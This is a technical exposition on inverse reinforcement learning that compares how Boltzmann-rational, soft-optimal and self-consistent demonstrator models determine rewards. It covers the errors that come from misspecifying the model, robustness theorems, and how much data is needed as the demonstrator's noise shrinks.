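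The rules also imply different times to decide. Suppose two prizes differ in value by 2.5 and will arrive in ten steps, and the demonstrator can choose between them now or when they arrive. At γ = 0.9, the difference is worth only 0.87 today, so a demonstrator that chooses now picks the worse prize 29 per cent of the time, compared with 7.6 per cent if it waits. A self-consistent demonstrator would therefore wait. A soft-optimal one would choose now, because the entropy bonus would be larger and come sooner. A Boltzmann-rational one expects to choose correctly either way, so it is indifferent.

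Fudenberg and Strzalecki proved that, within their family of rules, agents with κ = 0 prefer to decide early and agents with κ of 1 or more prefer to decide late. They argue that if people usually like to postpone decisions, this is a reason to allow κ above zero. The averaging rule also predicts postponement, so a preference for deciding late does not distinguish the effort of attention from a fear of mistakes.

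Terrible options separate the two better. Adding an option worth −10 to a single option worth 0 lowers the average by 0.0005, because the demonstrator almost never takes it. With κ = 1, the same addition lowers the value of the state by 0.693. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer one great option alone to the same option alongside several awful ones, since choosing takes effort and they sometimes make mistakes. A softmax chooser who cared only about mistakes would be almost indifferent between those two menus.

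An experimenter could also run the two-branch example with money as the reward, once as it stands and once with the worse action at Y made much worse. The self-consistent model predicts more trips to Y in the second version, the soft-optimal model predicts fewer, and the Boltzmann-rational model predicts no change. The effects are small at β = 1, so detecting the self-consistent demonstrator's rise in trips to Y from 56.9 to 60.6 per cent would take almost 3,000 choices in each version, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power.

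## When the same behaviour is read through the wrong model

With the same reward function, the noisy demonstrators in the two-branch example go to Y in 61, 57 and 47 per cent of runs. An observer who sees one of these frequencies and assumes the wrong demonstrator will infer the wrong reward. This is true even though Skalse and colleagues proved that Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies determine the reward equally precisely, up to potential shaping and successor-state redistribution.

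The two facts are compatible because an invariance partition only groups rewards that produce the same behaviour, without specifying what that behaviour is. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers are equally informative, since each gives different readings for different temperatures, but a reading of 40 means a hot day in Celsius and a cold day in Fahrenheit.

### One argument for all the noisy models

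A noisy demonstrator values a state by applying some rule M to the action values there. M is the maximum for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the average under its own softmax for a self-consistent one, and the log-sum-exp for a soft-optimal one. In each case the action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ M(Q(s',·)) ],

where Q(s',·) is the list of action values in s', and the demonstrator chooses by a softmax over Q. All three rules also have a shift property: if every action value in a state rises by c, the value of the state rises by c. This property is enough to determine the cells.

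Suppose the observer sees a policy π that gives every action positive probability. The softmax reveals the action values up to one unknown number per state, so

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + k(s).

By the shift property, the value of the state is

V(s) = M( (1/β) log π(·|s) ) + k(s).

The first term depends only on the policy. Let g(s) be its negative, so that k(s) = V(s) + g(s). Substituting this into the equation for Q gives

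r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + g(s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

The policy determines the first two terms, and the observer can choose any V. So if two rewards fit the policy with value functions V₁ and V₂, their expected rewards differ by shaping with Φ = V₁ − V₂. Any other difference between the two rewards comes from redistribution.

Conversely, shaping never changes the policy. If we subtract Φ(s) from every action value in s, the value of the state also falls by Φ(s), by the shift property. The new action values therefore solve the equation for the shaped reward, and their softmax is unchanged.

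The argument covers any other rule with the shift property, such as the choice-averse rule L − κ log m, but not a demonstrator that underestimates the value of every later state by 10 per cent, because when its action values all rise by c, the value it gives the state rises by only 0.9c. This demonstrator behaves like an agent with a discount factor of 0.81 instead of 0.9, so a different kind of shaping leaves its behaviour unchanged.

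The self-consistent demonstrator can have several self-consistent policies for the same reward. Shaping preserves all of them, but it can change which one a procedure chooses. For the agent that can stay in a room or leave, repeated substitution starting from zero finds the policy that stays 63 per cent of the time. If we shape the reward with a potential of 10 in the room, starting from zero is equivalent to starting from 10 in the original problem, and the procedure finds the policy that stays 99.995 per cent of the time.

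### Parallel sets of rewards

The assumed model enters the formula for r(s,a) only through g(s), the state offset.

| Assumed demonstrator | State offset g(s) |
| --- | --- |
| Soft-optimal | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | −(1/β) log max π(b\|s) |
| Self-consistent | (1/β) × entropy of π(·\|s) |

The probabilities in a state sum to 1, so the log-sum-exp of (1/β) log π is zero, and so is the soft-optimal offset. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, M is the largest log-probability. For a self-consistent one, it is the average log-probability, which equals the negative entropy.

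The observer turns a soft-optimal reading of a policy into a Boltzmann-rational one by adding g(s) to the reward of every action in s. A soft-optimal demonstrator may seek out a state partly for the freedom to choose at random there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality does not allow for that motive, so they must attribute the same attraction to a higher reward.

In the process with 10 states and 4 actions, each reading is a flat 10-dimensional set in the 40-dimensional space of expected rewards. The sets are parallel, because they all extend in the directions of potential shaping, and can differ only in their offsets. Two readings of a policy therefore either coincide or have no reward function in common.

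They coincide when the difference between their offsets is itself potential shaping. Relative to the soft-optimal reading, this requires a function Ψ for which

Ψ(s) = g(s) + γ E[Ψ(s')]

holds for every action in every state. Here Ψ(s) is the return of an agent that receives g(s) at each step, and the equation requires this return to be the same whatever the agent does. The offset is therefore shaping exactly when all policies collect the same discounted total of g from any given state.

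One such case is an offset that is the same in every state. If the agent in the two-room example goes right 90 per cent of the time from both rooms, the Boltzmann-rational offset at β = 1 is 0.105 in each. The observer then infers the same rewards under all three noisy models. The inferred rewards also match if the agent's actions never affect the next state.

In the two-branch example, the offset is shaping exactly when g(X) = g(Y), which requires the demonstrator to take its most likely action equally often at X and Y. It chooses evenly at X but takes the better action 92.4 per cent of the time at Y. At β = 1 the offsets are therefore 0.693 at X and 0.079 at Y, so the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal readings disagree.

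### Mistakes in both directions

Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator has the original reward, under which action b, the trip to Y, is better than a by 0.45. The demonstrator chooses b 47.4 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the more frequent action at S as optimal, and so wrongly concludes that a is better by log(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.103.

The whole error comes from the offsets in the observer's reading, which adds 0.693 to the rewards at X and 0.079 to those at Y. X then seems to be worth 0.693 and Y 0.579, or 0.624 and 0.521 after discounting. An agent that maximised this reward would go to X and earn nothing, although it could have earned 0.45 by going to Y.

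The opposite mistake can occur if the rewards at Y are −0.3 and −2.8 instead of 0.5 and −2. Then a is better than b by 0.27, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes b 43.3 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes soft-optimality expects the demonstrator to favour X because the choice there is even. Since the demonstrator goes to X only slightly more often than to Y, the observer concludes that the rewards at X are fairly low.

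In this case the offsets are subtracted from the true reward. The actions at X seem to be worth −0.693 and the better action at Y −0.379. After discounting, b looks better than a by 0.283, so an agent that maximised the inferred reward would go to Y and lose 0.27.

The next table shows how much better b looks than a under each combination of demonstrator and assumed model, for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. All the demonstrators have the original reward, so the correct answer is 0.45.

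| True demonstrator | Read as Boltzmann-rational | Read as self-consistent | Read as soft-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Self-consistent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Soft-optimal | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

Confusing the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models raises or lowers the inferred gap by 0.553. This error can reverse the decision if the true gap between the two actions is small. With a true gap of 1 in favour of b, every reading in the table would still favour b.

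In longer problems, the errors can add up over many steps. With m actions per state, mistaking one noisy demonstrator for another changes the reward in each state by between zero and (1/β) log m, always in the same direction, apart from shaping. An agent that maximises the misread reward can therefore lose at most

log m / (β(1 − γ))

in true return. With two actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6.93.

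Differences in the number of actions can produce large errors. In the earlier example, an agent at a junction chooses between a room with one exit and a room with ten. If each visit to the ten-exit room gives a reward of −1, a soft-optimal demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 still goes there 76 per cent of the time, because a free choice among ten exits is worth 2.30 to it. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the ten-exit room is better by 1.30. The choice of room is the only one that affects reward, so the inferred reward ranks all policies in reverse order.

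### Which wrong models still give the right answer?

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when a learner that assumes the wrong demonstrator model still reaches the right conclusion. Let f be the assumed model and g the true one. The learner returns a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. One then has to say which rewards count as equivalent, for instance those with the same optimal policies. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

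- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
- Any two rewards that give the same policy under f are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
- f and g are different.

A lemma shows that if f meets the third condition, it is robust to misspecification with g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. This means the true demonstrator (g) must behave as the assumed one (f) would with an equivalent reward.

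To prove this, suppose first that f is robust. By the second condition, for every R there is a reward t(R) with f(t(R)) = g(R), and by the first condition t(R) is equivalent to R. Conversely, suppose g(R) = f(t(R)) and the learner returns R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂), which is equivalent to R₂.

Suppose the learner needs only the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann-rational model is then robust to another demonstrator if and only if that demonstrator gives every action positive probability and its most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. This is because a learner using the model treats the most frequent actions as optimal and infers the rest from the sizes of the log-odds.

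An ε-greedy demonstrator satisfies the condition, so the learner would find the optimal policies but misjudge the value gaps. A demonstrator that adds independent probit noise to Q* also satisfies it, because the best action is still the most frequent.

Soft-optimal demonstrators fall outside this class, as the two-branch example shows. So do self-consistent demonstrators, which go to X more often than to Y when the actions at Y are worth 0.1 and −1, even though Y is better. Both account for their later noise when they choose, which can make an inferior action their most frequent one.

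The theorem also excludes demonstrators that never take some actions, because a Boltzmann-rational policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Skalse and Abate expect this to matter little in practice, since a sensible algorithm would treat a missing action as a rare one.

If the learner must order all policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models are robust only to a wrong value of β. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the ordering stays the same.

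The true β can depend on the whole reward function, so people may concentrate harder when more is at stake overall, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the two-branch example has β = 1 at S and β = 2 at Y, and the learner assumes β = 1 throughout. The learner then infers a gap of 5 at Y instead of 2.5. This error does not change the optimal policy, but it does change which branch looks better for a robot that takes the worse action at Y 15 per cent of the time. Going to Y would earn this robot 0.11 on average, but under the inferred reward the average is −0.23, so the robot would go to X and earn nothing.

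Skalse and Abate found no simple description of which demonstrators the soft-optimal model is robust to when only the optimal policies matter. The example with −0.3 and −2.8 at Y shows that Boltzmann-rational demonstrators are not among them.

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. When the goal is to recover the ordering of policies, it fails the third condition unless the problem has one state and two actions. When the goal is to recover only the optimal policies, the learner assumes that the demonstrator uses all the optimal actions and no others. It therefore infers the right actions only if the demonstrator did exactly that, in which case the model was correct. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator uses every action, so the learner concludes that all actions are equally good.

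This strict standard counts some fairly harmless errors as failures, such as the mistake about the walker who ignores an equally good bus. So the theorem does not mean that every violation of optimality leads to bad advice.

The noisy models are more robust because they reveal the scale of the reward, which the learner does not need to rank policies. Skalse and Abate expect the same of many other models. Suppose a demonstrator's policy varies continuously with its reward but does not depend on the reward's scale. If we shrink the reward towards zero, the policy stays the same, but by continuity it must also approach the policy for zero reward. The demonstrator would then behave the same way under every reward function, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about the reward.

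### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the all-or-nothing standard of equivalence with a limit ε on the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards. For both noisy models, the learner stays within the limit exactly when the true demonstrator behaves as the assumed one would under some reward within ε of the true reward. For the optimality model, no demonstrator other than the assumed one meets the limit if ε is small enough, because some rewards that produce the same optimal behaviour are more than ε apart.

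In the two-branch example, reading soft-optimal behaviour as Boltzmann-rational gives a distance of about 0.10, with the advantages of the uniformly random policy as representatives. Under the inferred reward, the two best plans swap places, but the worse action at Y is still by far the largest mistake. An agent loses 0.45 because of the swap, a fifth of the difference between the best and worst plans.

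Skalse and Abate proved that for any demonstrator model whose policy varies continuously with the reward, a small error in the predicted policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time. If some quirk lowers this to 49.75 per cent, the observer infers that coffee is better by 0.01, and the distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the largest possible.

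However, acting on this mistake reduces the return by only 0.01. The STARC distance measures losses relative to the range of possible returns, and this range is tiny in this example. Excluding small reward functions does not remove the problem, because shaping can make the numbers in a reward function large without changing any advantage.

Hong and colleagues proved a more hopeful bound, but it uses Euclidean distance, which is small in the tea example because all the numbers are small. Skalse and Abate also object to two of the bound's assumptions. One is that there is a unique best-fitting reward, which potential shaping usually rules out, and the other is a condition that may not hold in typical problems.

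The observer can also assume the right kind of demonstrator but the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that, for all three standard models, even an arbitrarily small error in either rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The only exception is that an error in the discount factor does not matter if actions never affect the next state.

For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the two-branch example discounts at 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.95. A reward function that gives −13.8 for the trip to Y, −10 at X, and 5 or 2.5 at Y fits the behaviour perfectly. At 0.95, going to Y is worth −9.05 and going to X is worth −9.5, which matches the observed gap of 0.45. At the true discount factor, going to Y is worth −9.3 and going to X is worth −9, so the inferred reward favours X. The observer could have avoided this error by choosing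 a reward function with zero reward for both trips, but nothing in the behaviour favours that choice.

This matters in practice because the discount factor is often hard to determine. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how strongly people discount future rewards vary widely.

### Can the data show which model is right?

If the reward function can be anything, an observer who watches one fixed environment cannot use behaviour to distinguish the noisy models, because the formula above produces a reward under each model for every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners shows that learning the demonstrator model together with the reward doesn't avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt by Shah and others to learn the two in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

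Restricting the reward function seems a natural way to make the models testable. For example, if the reward depends only on the state, most policies don't fit the models.

But this restriction still does not distinguish the noisy models from one another, because the offset g(s) also depends only on the state. If a state-only reward explains the policy under one model, adding the difference between the offsets gives a state-only reward that explains it under another. The data can therefore rule out all the noisy models together, but cannot support one over another. The same is true of any class of rewards that is closed under adding an arbitrary function of the state.

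Setting the reward of an anchor action to zero in each state does not help either, because every cell contains a reward that satisfies this convention.

Restricting the possible reward functions to rule out the offset can separate the models. In the two-branch example with β = 1, suppose the observer knows that exactly one action has a nonzero reward. The demonstrator splits its choices evenly at S and at X, and takes the better action at Y 92.4 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave this way if the worse action at Y had a reward of −2.5. With that reward, a self-consistent demonstrator would go to Y 46 per cent of the time and a soft-optimal one 37 per cent. No other reward function with a single nonzero reward makes either of these two models fit the observed choices.

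The conclusion is only as reliable as the restriction. A soft-optimal demonstrator would behave exactly the same way if it also received a reward of 0.55 for the trip to Y. An observer who wrongly ruled out that reward would identify the wrong model with great confidence.

Restricting the class of rewards also does little to make a wrong model safe to use. Skalse and Abate proved that if a model is robust to a demonstrator on a restricted class, that demonstrator behaves on the class like one to which the model is robust without the restriction. For example, when the ordering of policies matters, restricting the rewards does not make the Boltzmann-rational model robust to soft-optimal demonstrators, unless they behave within the class like Boltzmann-rational ones with a different β. The exception to the result is a model that is too ambiguous without the restriction but not with it.

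An experimenter who sets the rewards has much stronger information. Suppose the experimenter pays participants in proportion to the original rewards in the two-branch example, and they value money in proportion to its amount. The experimenter can then infer β from the choices at Y, because the reward gap there is known. Once β is known, the models predict different choices at S. If the participants are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it takes on average about 120 choices at S to make the record 100 times more probable under that model than under soft-optimality.

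An observer who doesn't know the rewards can compare behaviour in two environments, but only some changes between environments help distinguish the models. Suppose that in the second environment b sometimes leads to X instead of Y. The new frequencies at S do not distinguish the models, because the choices available at X and Y have not changed. A soft-optimal observer can explain a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour in both environments with rewards that make Y's soft value 0.5 higher than X's.

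Removing one of the two equally good actions at X is more revealing. Suppose the demonstrator went to Y 61 per cent of the time before the change. If it is Boltzmann-rational or self-consistent, X is worth as much as before and the frequency stays the same. If it is soft-optimal, X loses the bonus of 0.693, so the frequency rises to 75 per cent. Around a hundred choices at S would usually be enough to distinguish these predictions.

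To separate the Boltzmann-rational and self-consistent models, the observer can remove the worse action at Y instead. A self-consistent demonstrator would no longer have to allow for a mistake there, so it would go to Y 65 per cent of the time, while a Boltzmann-rational one would still go there 61 per cent of the time. These predictions hold for every reward function that fits the original choices, as long as removing an action does not change the rewards of the others.

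## What happens to the information as the noise vanishes

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1,000 almost never takes a clearly worse action, so it looks much like an optimal one. Yet its full policy determines the reward as precisely as it would at β = 1, because the invariance partition is the same at every β. In the two-branch example, the original reward's cell has three dimensions however weak the noise is, but five when there is no noise.

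### Where the two noisy policies end up

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator the limit is easy to find. In terms of advantages, its policy is

π(a|s) = exp(β A*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β A*(s,b)).

An optimal action has an advantage of zero, so its exponential is 1 at every β. The exponentials of all other actions shrink to zero as β grows. In the limit, the demonstrator therefore chooses each optimal action with equal probability.

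The soft-optimal demonstrator takes more work, because its action values also change with β. They approach the ordinary ones, since

V*(s) ≤ Vsoft(s) ≤ V*(s) + log|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

The lower bound holds because the demonstrator could follow a deterministic optimal policy, which earns V*(s) and no entropy bonus. The upper bound holds because no policy earns more than V*(s) in reward, and the bonus is at most (1/β) log|A| per step. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 6.93 apart at β = 1 and 0.069 apart at β = 100.

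The probability of worse actions therefore goes to zero here too, but sometimes only at a higher β. Later entropy can multiply the odds of a worse action by up to |A| to the power γ/(1 − γ), which is 512 in this case. An optimal action is sure to be more frequent than a worse one only when β times the gap between their values exceeds log 512, or about 6.2.

Ties behave differently. The soft values of two equally good actions can differ by an amount that shrinks like 1/β, but the softmax multiplies that difference by β, so its effect on the odds never goes away. Let W(s) be the limit of β(Vsoft(s) − V*(s)). Substituting into the soft Bellman equation and dropping the terms that vanish gives

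W(s) = log Σ exp(γ E[W(s')]),

where the sum runs over the optimal actions only. This is the soft Bellman equation at β = 1 for a problem with zero reward in which the worse actions no longer exist. In the limit, then, the demonstrator follows the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy, and it breaks ties towards branches that offer more optimal options later.

We can create a tie at S in the original two-branch example by lowering the better payoff at Y from 0.5 to 0. Both trips are then worth 0 to an optimal agent. X still has two optimal actions and Y has one, so W(X) = log 2 and W(Y) = 0. As the noise vanishes, the odds that a soft-optimal demonstrator takes a rather than b at S approach 2^0.9, or 1.87 to 1, which is a probability of 65.1 per cent. This probability rises slightly as the noise falls, from 62.5 per cent at β = 1 to 64.7 per cent at β = 2. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator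 takes a half the time at every β.

Belomestny and colleagues say that the soft-optimal policy approximates a uniform distribution over the best actions as the noise vanishes. This is true at X, where nothing follows the choice, but false at S.

The uneven split carries no extra information about the reward. W depends only on which actions are optimal, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so an observer who knows the set of optimal actions can calculate the 65/35 split in advance. Both limiting policies use every optimal action, so each determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, like any maximally supportive optimal policy.

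The noisy models also lead to more similar inferences as the noise vanishes. An observer who sees the soft-optimal demonstrator split 65/35 at S and assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that a is better by 0.624/β, which is 0.006 at β = 100. Less noise makes it less important to know which noisy model is right, but also makes the reward harder to measure under either.

### How the partition can jump

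Two reward functions can produce different policies at every finite β and the same policy in the limit. Take the original reward, which has a value gap of 2.5 at Y, and the one that makes X terrible, which has a gap of 1. At β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at Y takes the worse action with a probability of about 1 in 70 billion under the first and 1 in 22,000 under the second. Both probabilities are close to zero, but an observer who knows them exactly can still recover the gaps from the log-odds.

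As the noise vanishes, the size of the gaps can be recovered only from very small probabilities. If the observer knew the policy only to six decimal places, the worse action would appear to have probability zero once βΔ passed about 14.5, where Δ is the gap.

What the observer learns therefore depends on whether the amount of data or β goes to infinity first. With unlimited data at each finite β, the observer can determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution, however large β is. If β goes to infinity first, the observer can learn only the sets of optimal actions. Real observers have finite data and a demonstrator with some noise, so they lose information gradually as β grows.

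### Counting observations

Consider a single choice between two actions with value gap Δ, and let x = βΔ. The demonstrator takes the worse action with probability p = 1/(1 + eˣ). To see how much one observation reveals about x, we can ask how fast its log-probability changes as x changes. The derivative is p if the demonstrator takes the better action and −(1 − p) if it takes the worse one. The average of its square is the Fisher information:

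(1 − p) p² + p (1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

After n independent choices, the standard error of the estimated x is roughly 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

The information is greatest when the two options are equally likely, where it equals one quarter. For large x it is close to e⁻ˣ, so each additional unit of βΔ multiplies the number of choices the observer needs by about 2.7. The table shows this number for a standard error of 0.1 in βΔ and for one equal to 10 per cent of the gap.

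| βΔ | Frequency of the worse action | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 in βΔ | Choices for a standard error of 10% of Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 | 40,100 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 430 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 510 | 510 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 950 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 8.3% | 1,300 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 15,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 2.2 million | 22,000 |

The last entry is optimistic. At βΔ = 10, the observer expects one mistake in 22,000 choices and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, in which case the standard error formula is no longer reliable.

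A record without mistakes still gives a lower bound on the gap Δ. If the demonstrator takes the same action 1,000 times in a row, the observer can be 95 per cent confident that it takes the other action less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so βΔ is at least 5.8. This means Δ is at least 5.8 at β = 1, but the bound is only 0.058 at β = 100. Ten times as much data raises the bound on βΔ only to 8.1. As β grows, the bound on Δ falls towards zero, leaving only the inequality that an optimal demonstrator provides.

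The gaps that a fixed record can measure become smaller as β grows. With 1,000 choices in a state, the observer can usefully estimate values of βΔ between about 0.13, which is two standard errors from zero, and 5, where the record contains about seven mistakes. At β = 1, those are gaps from 0.13 to 5. At β = 100, they are gaps from 0.0013 to 0.05. The less noisy demonstrator is therefore good for measuring small gaps, but gaps well above its range all produce the same record. The gaps of 0.45 and 2.5 in the two-branch example are both far too large to measure at β = 100.

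In longer problems, the observer also has to wait for the demonstrator to reach a state. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that starts at S visits X in 1.1 per cent of runs at β = 10 and in about one run in 8,100 at β = 20. The tie at X is easy to recognise from a few dozen visits, but at β = 20 the observer needs hundreds of thousands of runs to collect them.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less, but an observer can learn everything it reveals from a finite record, whereas an estimate of a softmax gap never becomes exact. For a demonstrator that takes one action in each state, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that its reward estimate is exact once the record includes every state the demonstrator visits. If each of m states appears in at least a fraction q of runs, the chance that N runs miss any of them is at most m(1 − q)^N.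 With three states and q = 5 per cent, 80 runs are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

### The best amount of noise

The two right-hand columns of the table move differently because a standard error of 0.1 is a much coarser result for a small βΔ than for a large one. When the observer knows β, the relative error in Δ is the same as the relative error in βΔ, which is

1/( x √(n p(1 − p)) ).

The best noise level therefore maximises x² p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives x(1 − 2p) = 2, so x ≈ 2.4. At this noise level the demonstrator takes the worse action about 8 per cent of the time, and 230 choices are enough to measure the gap to within 10 per cent.

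More noise than this also reduces the information in each choice. As β goes to zero, the information about Δ from one choice approaches β²/4, so halving an already small β quadruples the number of observations required. This loss is much slower than the exponential loss as β goes to infinity. The partition also changes abruptly at β = 0, where a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses uniformly under every reward function, so all reward functions share a single cell.

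No single β is best for measuring every gap. In the two-branch example, the best β is 0.96 for the gap of 2.5 at Y and 5.3 for the gap of 0.45 at S. With β = 5.3, the same formula gives about 350,000 visits to measure the gap at Y to within 10 per cent. An experimenter who could vary the noise, for instance by putting participants under time pressure, would learn more by using several noise levels than by searching for the best one. This assumes that time pressure changes only β and not what people value.

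An observer who wants to know only which action is better should prefer as little noise as possible. At βΔ = 0.1, the observer needs more than a thousand choices for the more frequent action to be the better one with 95 per cent probability. At βΔ = 2.4, the majority of three choices is right 98 per cent of the time, and at βΔ = 10 a single choice is almost always enough. Whether a skilled demonstrator is more informative than a careless one therefore depends on whether the observer needs to know the optimal policy or the size of the gaps.

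### Continuity and the scale of rewards

Both noisy policies depend only on β times the reward, so removing the noise is equivalent to scaling the reward up without limit at a fixed β. In the limit, the demonstrator is optimal and its behavior no longer depends on the reward's scale.

By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a continuous demonstrator model can be unaffected by the reward's scale only if it gives every reward the same policy. The optimality model is unaffected by scale but gives different rewards different policies, so it cannot be continuous, and its policy jumps at ties. If Y pays 0.001 more than X, an optimal demonstrator always goes to Y, and if Y pays 0.001 less, it always goes to X. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 goes to Y 50.02 per cent of the time in the first case and 49.98 per cent in the second.

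The theorem also applies to demonstrators who make mistakes. A person who concentrates harder when less is at stake might choose tea 73 per cent of the time whether it is better than coffee by 1 or by 0.001. Their choices are noisy but do not depend on the scale of the reward. If coffee were better by 0.001 instead, they would choose tea only 27 per cent of the time, so the model is discontinuous at zero reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a continuous model could respond to scale only for rewards near zero, but they find this somewhat unnatural.

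They also proved that a continuous model cannot produce every policy with positive action probabilities if its cells match the orderings of policies exactly. A rough count in the two-branch example shows why. A policy there has three free probabilities, one for each state. The reward has three free value gaps after accounting for shaping and redistribution, but ignoring scale leaves only two free quantities, which are too few to cover all the policies. So a continuous model that determines the ordering and can produce every such policy must reveal more than the ordering. The two standard noisy models also reveal the scale of the reward in units of 1/β.

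### Small errors in the observed policy

A finite record gives the observer a slightly wrong policy, and so does a slightly wrong demonstrator model. Skalse and Abate treat both errors as perturbations and give a condition for when they are harmless. Suppose the observed policy may be off by up to δ, and the observer wants to infer a reward within ε of the true one. This works if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Skalse and Abate call a demonstrator model with this property "separating".

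To prove this, suppose the model is separating and the observed policy is within δ of the model policy for the true reward. Any reward that explains the observed policy then has a model policy within δ of the true reward's, so the two rewards are within ε of each other. If the model is not separating, some pair of rewards more than ε apart has model policies within δ of each other. A demonstrator with the first reward could then behave as the model predicts for the second, and the observer would infer the wrong reward.

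No continuous model is separating for any ε below 1 when we measure rewards by the STARC distance and policies by something like Euclidean distance. This is because, as in the earlier example of tea and coffee, continuity makes two tiny, opposite rewards produce nearly the same policy. Skalse and Abate concede that such tiny rewards are unlikely to be a demonstrator's true reward or a learner's guess, and suggest restricting the set of rewards.

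Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that the result still holds if the restricted set contains every reward function of some fixed Euclidean size, since shaping can make the numbers in a reward function large without widening its value gaps. Fixing the reward's size after removing shaping and redistribution avoids this problem. For a given β and every ε, the noisy models are then separating with some positive δ, because a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set has a continuous inverse.

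That δ still shrinks towards zero as the noise vanishes, because rewards that share their optimal actions then produce almost the same policy. The original reward and the one that makes X terrible are 0.79 apart in STARC distance. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes to Y 61 per cent of the time under the first and practically always under the second. The difference falls to 1.1 percentage points at β = 10 and 0.012 at β = 20. Small errors in the policy can therefore distort the inferred reward both when βΔ is close to zero and when it is large. The distortion does little harm when βΔ is close to zero, but when βΔ is large it can do serious harm if the inferred reward is later used for an agent that has to choose among inferior actions.

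### Noise in recent error bounds

Recent guarantees for reward estimation contain the same effect, but their different error measures make it easy to miss. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the reward error for a soft-optimal demonstrator. The term in the bound that comes from estimating the policy has a factor of 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on every action probability. With two actions, this factor is 2.9 at βΔ = 2 and 148 at βΔ = 10. According to the paper, the term can be large when behaviour is nearly deterministic.

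It also suggests keeping estimated probabilities away from zero in practice. This prevents infinite estimates but limits how large a gap the observer can infer. If no probability may fall below 1 per cent, the largest gap the observer can infer between two actions is 4.6/β. At β = 10, the observer would estimate the gap of 2.5 at Y as 0.46.

Belomestny and colleagues obtain bounds that seem to point the other way. They show that with |A| actions, whose soft values in a state differ by at most Γ, every probability is at least

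1/(1 + (|A| − 1) exp(βΓ)).

The bound on the squared error depends on the logarithm of the smallest probability, and the magnitude of that logarithm grows only in proportion to β. For smooth action values and long enough records, the upper and lower bounds both depend on β and the number of observations N through 1/(β²N). At a fixed N, less noise (a larger β) therefore gives a smaller error.

This is because they weight each action's error by how often the demonstrator takes it. For the worse of two actions, the squared error in the gap is about 1/(β²np) when p is small. Multiplying by p leaves 1/(β²n), which removes the exponential loss. Suppose βΔ is 10 and the observer infers 20. The inferred gap is twice the true one, but the weighted root-mean-square error is only 0.07 in units of 1/β, because the demonstrator so rarely takes the worse action.

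The bound with 1/√p uses a similar weighting. Since Belomestny and colleagues lose only a logarithmic factor in converting policy error into reward error, the square root probably comes more from the method of proof than from a real loss by that measure. The loss is real if every action counts equally. The weighted measure is adequate for predicting the demonstrator, but it is misleading if the reward is for a robot that cannot perform the better action at Y, because then it matters how bad the worse action is.

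Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They weight the error by the curvature of the function their method minimises. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the squared weighted error shrinks like d/(βn), where n is the number of recorded runs. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

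For a single choice between two actions, with Δ as the only unknown, the curvature is βp(1 − p). Dividing the rate by this curvature gives a squared error in Δ of about 1/(β²np(1 − p)), the same as in the calculation above. The exponential loss enters through the curvature, and a better algorithm cannot avoid it.

The upper bound applies only once n is large enough. In the two-action case, the required n is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). When mistakes are rare, this is about the average number of choices it takes to see one, which is 8 or 9 at βΔ = 2 and 22,000 at βΔ = 10. For n above this threshold, the error in predicting the demonstrator's runs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, shrinks like d/n for any β.
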